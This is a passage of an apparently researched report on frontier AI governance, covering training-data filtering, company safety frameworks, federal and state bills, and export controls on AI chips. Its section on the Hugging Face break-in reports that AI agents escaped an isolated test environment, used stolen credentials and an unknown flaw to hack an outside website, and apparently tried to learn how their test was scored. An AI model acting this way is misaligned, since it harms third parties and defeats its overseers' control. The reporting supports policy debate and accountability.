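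This argument is strong for spam, simple scams and routine malware. It is weaker for GLM-5.3, which built full browser exploits that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could not build. Closed models could build them too, but their providers could watch for misuse. The privacy and independence arguments apply to nearly all open models, whereas the added risk depends on a few abilities in the most capable ones. If a developer can find a way to leave those abilities out, it could therefore release open models that keep most of the benefits.

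### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can try to limit misuse of open-weight models by filtering the training data. If a model never learned a subject, removing its refusals won't reveal any knowledge of it. Anyone who wants to misuse it has to teach it the subject, which takes data, expertise and computing power.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, tested the effect of removing texts on biological threats from the training data of small models, which had 6.9 billion weights and were trained from scratch. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the request.

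That exception matters more as models learn to search the web, because a filtered model can look up information that was removed from its training data. Filtering would still hinder a novice who does not know which document to look for, but it would do less to hinder a specialist who already has the right papers.

Other results from 2025 were less encouraging. In an experiment at Anthropic, filtering text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons removed only about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. Evo 2, an open model that generates DNA sequences, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Another research team restored part of the missing ability by training the model on human viruses. The data was public, as much biological data is.

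Distillation can also pass on dangerous abilities through answers about other subjects, which Anthropic attributes to general reasoning. If Anthropic is right, filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data will leave some of the danger in place, and perhaps more as models improve. *Deep Ignorance* cannot settle this, because its models were far smaller than GLM-5.3.

Hacking is an even harder case, because models learn to write software, repair it and find its flaws from the same code. A developer that removed that code would lose the coding ability its customers want. Filtering biology data would sacrifice less, since few users need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But every developer near the frontier would have to filter its data, because anyone who wanted the missing knowledge could get it from a single capable model trained without a filter.

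## How evaluation results lead to decisions by companies and governments

The fourth premise of the argument for provider rules is that a provider is willing to enforce them and answers to someone if it does not. That willingness is put to a hard test when the company's own evaluation suggests, before a model goes on sale, that the model is dangerous, and managers must decide whether to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework for this decision that sets out in advance which test results call for which safeguards. The frameworks have led to delays and restrictions, but each company can rewrite its own.

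### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In hacking, Critical means a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

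A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and a separate report on safeguards, then recommends what to do. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI went through this process with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the model did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. It also promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's hacking abilities before release. On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful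 cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. OpenAI published its system card, a public safety report on the model, two days later.

OpenAI treated an unclear result as a reason for caution, which matters because clear results are becoming rarer. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it found that possibility increasingly hard to rule out with confidence and said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The wording of a threshold is also open to interpretation. Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6 Astra later captured, had no active defenders, so people could disagree about whether it was a well-protected target.

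Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to one. Under the September 2025 version, it reviews a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews large-scale internal use.

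### Rules that a company can rewrite

Anthropic once made an unusually strong promise in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped this promise in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had.

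Companies have changed their frameworks in both directions:

| Company | Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Tests due every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Separate reports on whether safeguards work | Tighter |
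| Anthropic | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | No promise to pause | Looser |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Risk Reports on all its deployed models, and a public roadmap of safety goals | Tighter |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | A trust that appoints some of its directors can request outside review of Risk Reports | Tighter |
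| OpenAI | By November 2026 | Safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use to release | Tighter |

Some of the looser rules have reasonable explanations. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had improved the tests. But Anthropic itself had written the rule, reported the breach, judged that it did little harm and then relaxed the requirement. The May 2025 change, which narrowed a security standard, is harder to defend because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard, eight days later.

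Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it dropped the pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The argument is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, its customers move to models with weaker safeguards.

This is a good argument against some unilateral pauses, but it also applies to any safeguard that drives customers away, including a classifier that blocks harmless requests. If every company may relax its rules to match its least careful rival, that rival sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI tried to limit this danger when it introduced its own exception in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, promising to announce any such adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI still judges whether those conditions hold.

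The person who led Anthropic's rewrite defends it in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing in part that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Critics see a broken promise, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider companies' safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, since OpenAI did pause work on Astra, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence of what the company will do under pressure.

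Reputation, customers and liability might restrain companies even when their own rules do not. Reputation gives companies a reason to explain changes publicly, as Anthropic did, but it didn't stop Anthropic from making this change. Customers notice when a classifier blocks their work but rarely see what happens in a company's laboratory, so their pressure often favours looser safeguards. The Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers, wanted Anthropic to give up limits. Liability could be a stronger restraint, and a break-in by OpenAI's models has tested it.

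### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

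OpenAI's ban on breaking into other people's systems did not apply because it binds customers, and OpenAI was running the models itself, so it had no customer to warn or account to close. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The only rules that could have prevented the break-in were OpenAI's own rules for testing, which OpenAI alone enforced. Anthropic later found that its models had also entered real systems during tests.

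In August, OpenAI paused training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, it was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. This is good evidence that a leading company will choose to slow down, although many of these measures came only after OpenAI's models had attacked another company.

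California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on general state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although these were not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

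California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to the company's practices, and these remedies would matter more. Such an order could restrain OpenAI's testing, which a usage policy cannot do, but a court will decide on it only long after the attack.

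### The June order and its unpublished framework

The US government already had a role in model releases before the break-in. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to lead work on classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues stress in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement and sets no penalty for not participating.

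The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. Secret tests are harder to train for, and attackers might learn something from published ones. But secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether officials treat all companies alike.

The order called for a detailed framework within 60 days. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but it has kept the framework secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the review, a model must stay in a high-security environment, where only certain employees can use it and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part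 and have asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

The framework excludes open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and states that it does not restrict them once released. A person blocked by an American provider could use one of these models instead. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller and open-source developers worry that buyers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

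The best-known government review took place before the framework was finished. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration cleared them for a broad launch. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Nobody has published a list of reviewed models, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials have used the framework since August.

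The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. Two weeks before OpenAI's decision, the government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, so OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, also warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes an involuntary approval system.

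That description fits the GPT-5.6 case well, even though the delay lasted less than two weeks. A president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress, as Just Security points out, but a company that gives in to an informal request has nothing to challenge in court. The provider does answer to someone here, but neither the company nor the public can know what it has to do to satisfy them.

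### Who tests, who sees the result and who can stop a release

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Anthropic circulated a competing draft, which became public in October.

| Rules | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
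|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company and testers it invites | Company leaders; the public gets a summary | The company |
| June 2026 order | The government, if the developer agrees | Government officials | Nobody, under the order itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer; the European Commission can run its own tests | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public gets a summary; the state gets reports on internal risks and incidents | No state official |
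| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The public gets a summary; a state office gets incident reports | No state official |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer; licensed verifiers assess the largest companies | Verifiers see unredacted records; the public gets redacted reports | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review |
| Anthropic's draft (bill) | The developer and registered evaluators | Evaluators; the Commerce Department, if they find an imminent risk | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

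Of the laws already passed, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority stop a release. Article 55 covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but leave Article 55 in place.

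Unlike the American framework, Article 55 also applies to open-weight models above the threshold. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. However, the Act largely exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with EU and California law, reflects this emphasis, covering released models but models in internal use only in some cases.

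SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise and can change its framework if it publishes the reasons. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, would not qualify on that ground.

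New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that rule.

### Two proposals for a federal power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would add outside scrutiny and an emergency power to these transparency rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious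 injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. It could be fined up to $10 million a day for violations. Because the power covers internal use, officials could in principle stop a dangerous test, which no usage policy can do. But they would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, a much higher bar than the one OpenAI used when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger.

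The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reports, targeting laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises the worry that this would be a poor trade if the federal office lacked the staff to do its job.

Despite the dispute over it, Anthropic's draft bill has similarities to the FRONTIER Act. Both would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and both use similar thresholds for deaths and damage. The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model instead of stopping it itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other agency could suspend a model. Companies could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend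 on the findings.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because its emergency power is weaker and it gives officials less room to write detailed rules. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock acknowledging a reason for the weaker power, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger one. Anthropic, whose models the government restricted in June, has an obvious interest in this concern, but the concern is fair, since a federal judge found in August that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

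Another critic, thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to suspend a model immediately and debate the decision afterwards, because frontier AI can cause irreversible harm. thezvi also objects that Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws in return for a weak federal standard, and that its thresholds are so high that the Hugging Face break-in would fall below them. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the thresholds came from California law, that the company would revise the wording on state powers, and that the draft does require companies to report when a model escapes and reaches outside systems. The break-in would therefore have led to a report but probably not to a suspension.

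The FRONTIER Act's approach to emergencies seems better, because a 45-day suspension followed by a hearing limits the harm of a mistaken order, while a judge who must first be convinced of an imminent catastrophe may act too late. Bullock considers the rules on evaluators' access to information better in Anthropic's draft. Congress could combine the two. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the draft as one of several competing proposals. Without such a law, the government's most forceful way to stop a release remains an export control, which it used against Anthropic in June.

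## Export controls on advanced chips and rented computing power

Before the June order against Anthropic, the United States had used export controls on AI mainly to limit who could buy advanced chips. These limits are meant to reduce a country's computing power, so that its developers train smaller models, train them less often or run them for fewer users. Chip controls do not require anyone to read customers' requests, which makes them attractive against users whom a provider cannot see or keep out. However, they act slowly, and Chinese developers have several ways around them.

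### Where the chain can break

| Way around the control | What it gives a developer | Main American response |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Restricted chips at home | Prosecutions, and licences for shipments to transit countries |
| Renting abroad | The use of restricted chips in another country | The remote-access rule of November 2026 |
| Domestic chips | A substitute, usually a weaker one | Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory |
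| Efficiency | A better model from the same computing power | None |
| Distillation | Abilities copied from another company's model | Account bans by providers and threats of sanctions |

Developers can get more computing power by smuggling chips, renting capacity or using domestically produced chips. They can also do more with the computing power they have through efficiency gains and distillation, which no chip rule can prevent.

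Chip controls take months or years to affect states and rival developers, because chips bought before a restriction keep working after it. They do almost nothing to stop one fraudster with an API account, because the chips that process the fraudster's requests are in the provider's own data centre, where no export rule on China affects them. If the provider closes the account, the fraudster can rent a server with eight chips and run a small open-weight model on it. Eight chips are about 1% of the limit in the newest American rule, which applies only to companies from certain countries.

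Export controls on chips affect misuse indirectly. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so if a chip shortage delayed the next one by six months, a ban by Anthropic or OpenAI would stay effective six months longer against users who would otherwise switch to that model.

### From the first rules to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. Whether a chip was restricted depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded by selling China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. A year later BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments through third countries,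 according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The H800s already in China stayed in use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them. That same month, BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders. The Trump administration never enforced it.

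Nvidia had meanwhile designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began to require a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. McGuire opposed the decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, noting that the US government had never before approved such a powerful AI chip for China. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that the US government takes a 25% cut of the sales and still bars Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Beijing also discouraged H200 purchases, and Reuters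 reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told customs agents the chip was not permitted. Since both governments now limit what Chinese companies buy, a shortage of Nvidia chips in China is not by itself evidence that the American controls work.

### A limit on rented chips

These rules governed where chips went, and mostly left Chinese companies free to rent chips that stayed abroad. BIS had advised that a company renting out computing power exports nothing, because it ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Later, in March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised.

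BIS changed its approach with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre gives companies headquartered in restricted countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, of which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

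TPP is the measure of chip computing power that BIS has used since 2023:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 counts each step as one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can do about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but b is half as large, so its TPP is the same.

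The limit is therefore 12,000,000 / 15,800, or roughly 750 H100s. The H200 has the same TPP. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a limit of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with Blackwell chips at about 36,000 TPP each.

Under this limit, a data centre can rent much less computing power to Chinese companies than under the earlier rules. BIS says those rules already required a licence if a Chinese company was a data centre's main user, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese company could have rented 49,000 without exceeding that threshold. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia had set a similar limit earlier in November, telling operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

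The limit is also below the size of recent Chinese training runs. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates how many Blackwell chips five models would have needed for runs of about two to three months. The last column divides those estimates by 330.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Multiple of the new limit |
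|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 1.5–1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 3–4.5 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | 1,100–1,650 | 3.3–5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 6–7.6 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2,000–3,000 | 6–9 |

All of these are small compared with the roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips that were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Unemployment Labs. That number is about 110 times the limit.

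A customer could still train a large model within the limit by renting the chips for long enough, because TPP measures speed. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 35% of their peak, as Unemployment Labs assumes, they would do about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The model's design would be a year old by the time training finished, which would seriously handicap a developer competing with American companies but matter much less to a military institute with a fixed task.

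### What suppliers and data centres must check

BIS expects a supplier to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies from restricted countries own or control any of the customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this, then under the rule BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. An operator that keeps poor records may therefore be unable to buy more chips, which gives it a reason to check its customers even in countries where American officials cannot inspect the data centre.

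The checks extend beyond the direct customer. A European firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company falls under the rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit if the sites operate as a single pool, because BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres. Separate small rentals in unconnected data centres appear to stay under the limit. They would be awkward for training one large model but suitable for running many copies of a finished one.

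The obligation also continues after delivery. If an operator bought its chips for local customers and later lets Chinese companies use more than the limit, it needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not said how it will judge applications, or what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence when the 90 days end.

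The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, but the supplier must report the arrangement. Systems that generate new text or images do not qualify, though an operator may struggle to tell from outside whether a tenant's chips are ranking videos or training a language model.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to restricted users higher there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the shipments. The exemption does not apply to the limit on rented chips, so an American company may import chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent large numbers of them to ByteDance.

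### An earlier proposal for customer checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government have cloud companies verify customers who rent enough computing power to develop frontier models. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argue that control over rented chips can be more precise than control over sales, because a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time, while a seller can do neither after delivering a chip.

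Egan and Heim's threshold was meant to identify frontier development, and officials would have adjusted it as the technology changed. The 2026 rule instead depends on the customer's home country. It does nothing about a dangerous project by an American or French company, but a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to forecast the weather needs a licensed data centre. This makes sense if the aim is to slow China's AI industry. Egan and Heim's design is better for preventing misuse, because the purpose and size of a project matter more than the customer's home country.

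Customer checks would also give governments better information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs these checks to enforce its existing controls and to learn how companies get around those controls. But customer checks cannot replace a provider's usage monitoring, because a firm that rents out bare chips normally does not see the requests sent to models running on them.

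Courts may have to decide whether BIS can impose the whole rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority to control remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS tries to avoid needing that authority by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips, which existing law covers. This argument is strongest for new shipments and weakest for a foreign operator that received its chips years ago.

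China's Foreign Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two countries and threatened countermeasures, according to VOA.

### How many chips smugglers deliver

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a third country and forward them with false papers. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport declared as ordinary computer parts. The servers contained AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips also reach China through universities.

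In the largest American case, about 190 times the size of the Malaysian seizure, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, but Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

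Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Because undetected chips can't be counted directly, Epoch combined two estimates, one based on reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on reports of sellers inside China.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
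| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates agree, but they are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk started from the figure by CNAS, an American think tank, and Epoch AI based part of its method for counting sellers on the same work. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 listings it found for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable.

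Epoch AI's total also depends heavily on the assumption that journalists and officials detect about a quarter of smuggling, which Epoch AI based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases had brought 150,000 H100-equivalents to China, for example, a detection rate of 25% would imply a total of 600,000, while a rate of 75% would imply only 200,000.

Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the leak is serious. Its figures imply that China had legally acquired or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end, a third at the central estimate and well over half at the high end.

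### Megaspeed and Nvidia's testimony

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is for a seller to know where its chips are. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onwards, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in storage or in data centres that Nvidia did not visit. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

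The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, but prosecutors have brought no public charges against her, and Jensen Huang has said he does not believe the suspicion. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Rush Doshi, a former White House official for China policy, said on X that the controversy had driven the remote-access rule.

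At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

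Chip sellers face the same difficulty as AI providers whose customers resell access. Both know the buyer but not the user, and both earn money from sales that a stricter check might prevent. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records committee chairman Tim Scott asking whether companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight". The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to report their location, so that sellers would not have to rely on visits that customers can block.

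### Traces of restricted chips in Chinese models

Published weights can reveal which chips a developer used. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Hopper chips, which include the H100, H200 and H800, have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Unemployment Labs recovered traces of the starting numbers from finished models and searched for the settings that would reproduce them. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

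Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group have features that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This is strong evidence that the companies had access to chips that the United States does not let them buy, but not proof that they broke the law, since they may have rented the chips abroad before November. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and of using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

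The same study found that other Chinese developers were still using older chips. The newest models it could analyse from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi were consistent with the use of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and the study found no trace of Nvidia hardware in that model. A company can therefore train a large model without Nvidia, though one example does not show at what cost.

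### Chinese chips and the shortage

China's own factories have not made up for the chips blocked by export controls. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. Most of those Nvidia chips were weakened to comply with the controls, but Chinese companies still ordered them in large numbers.

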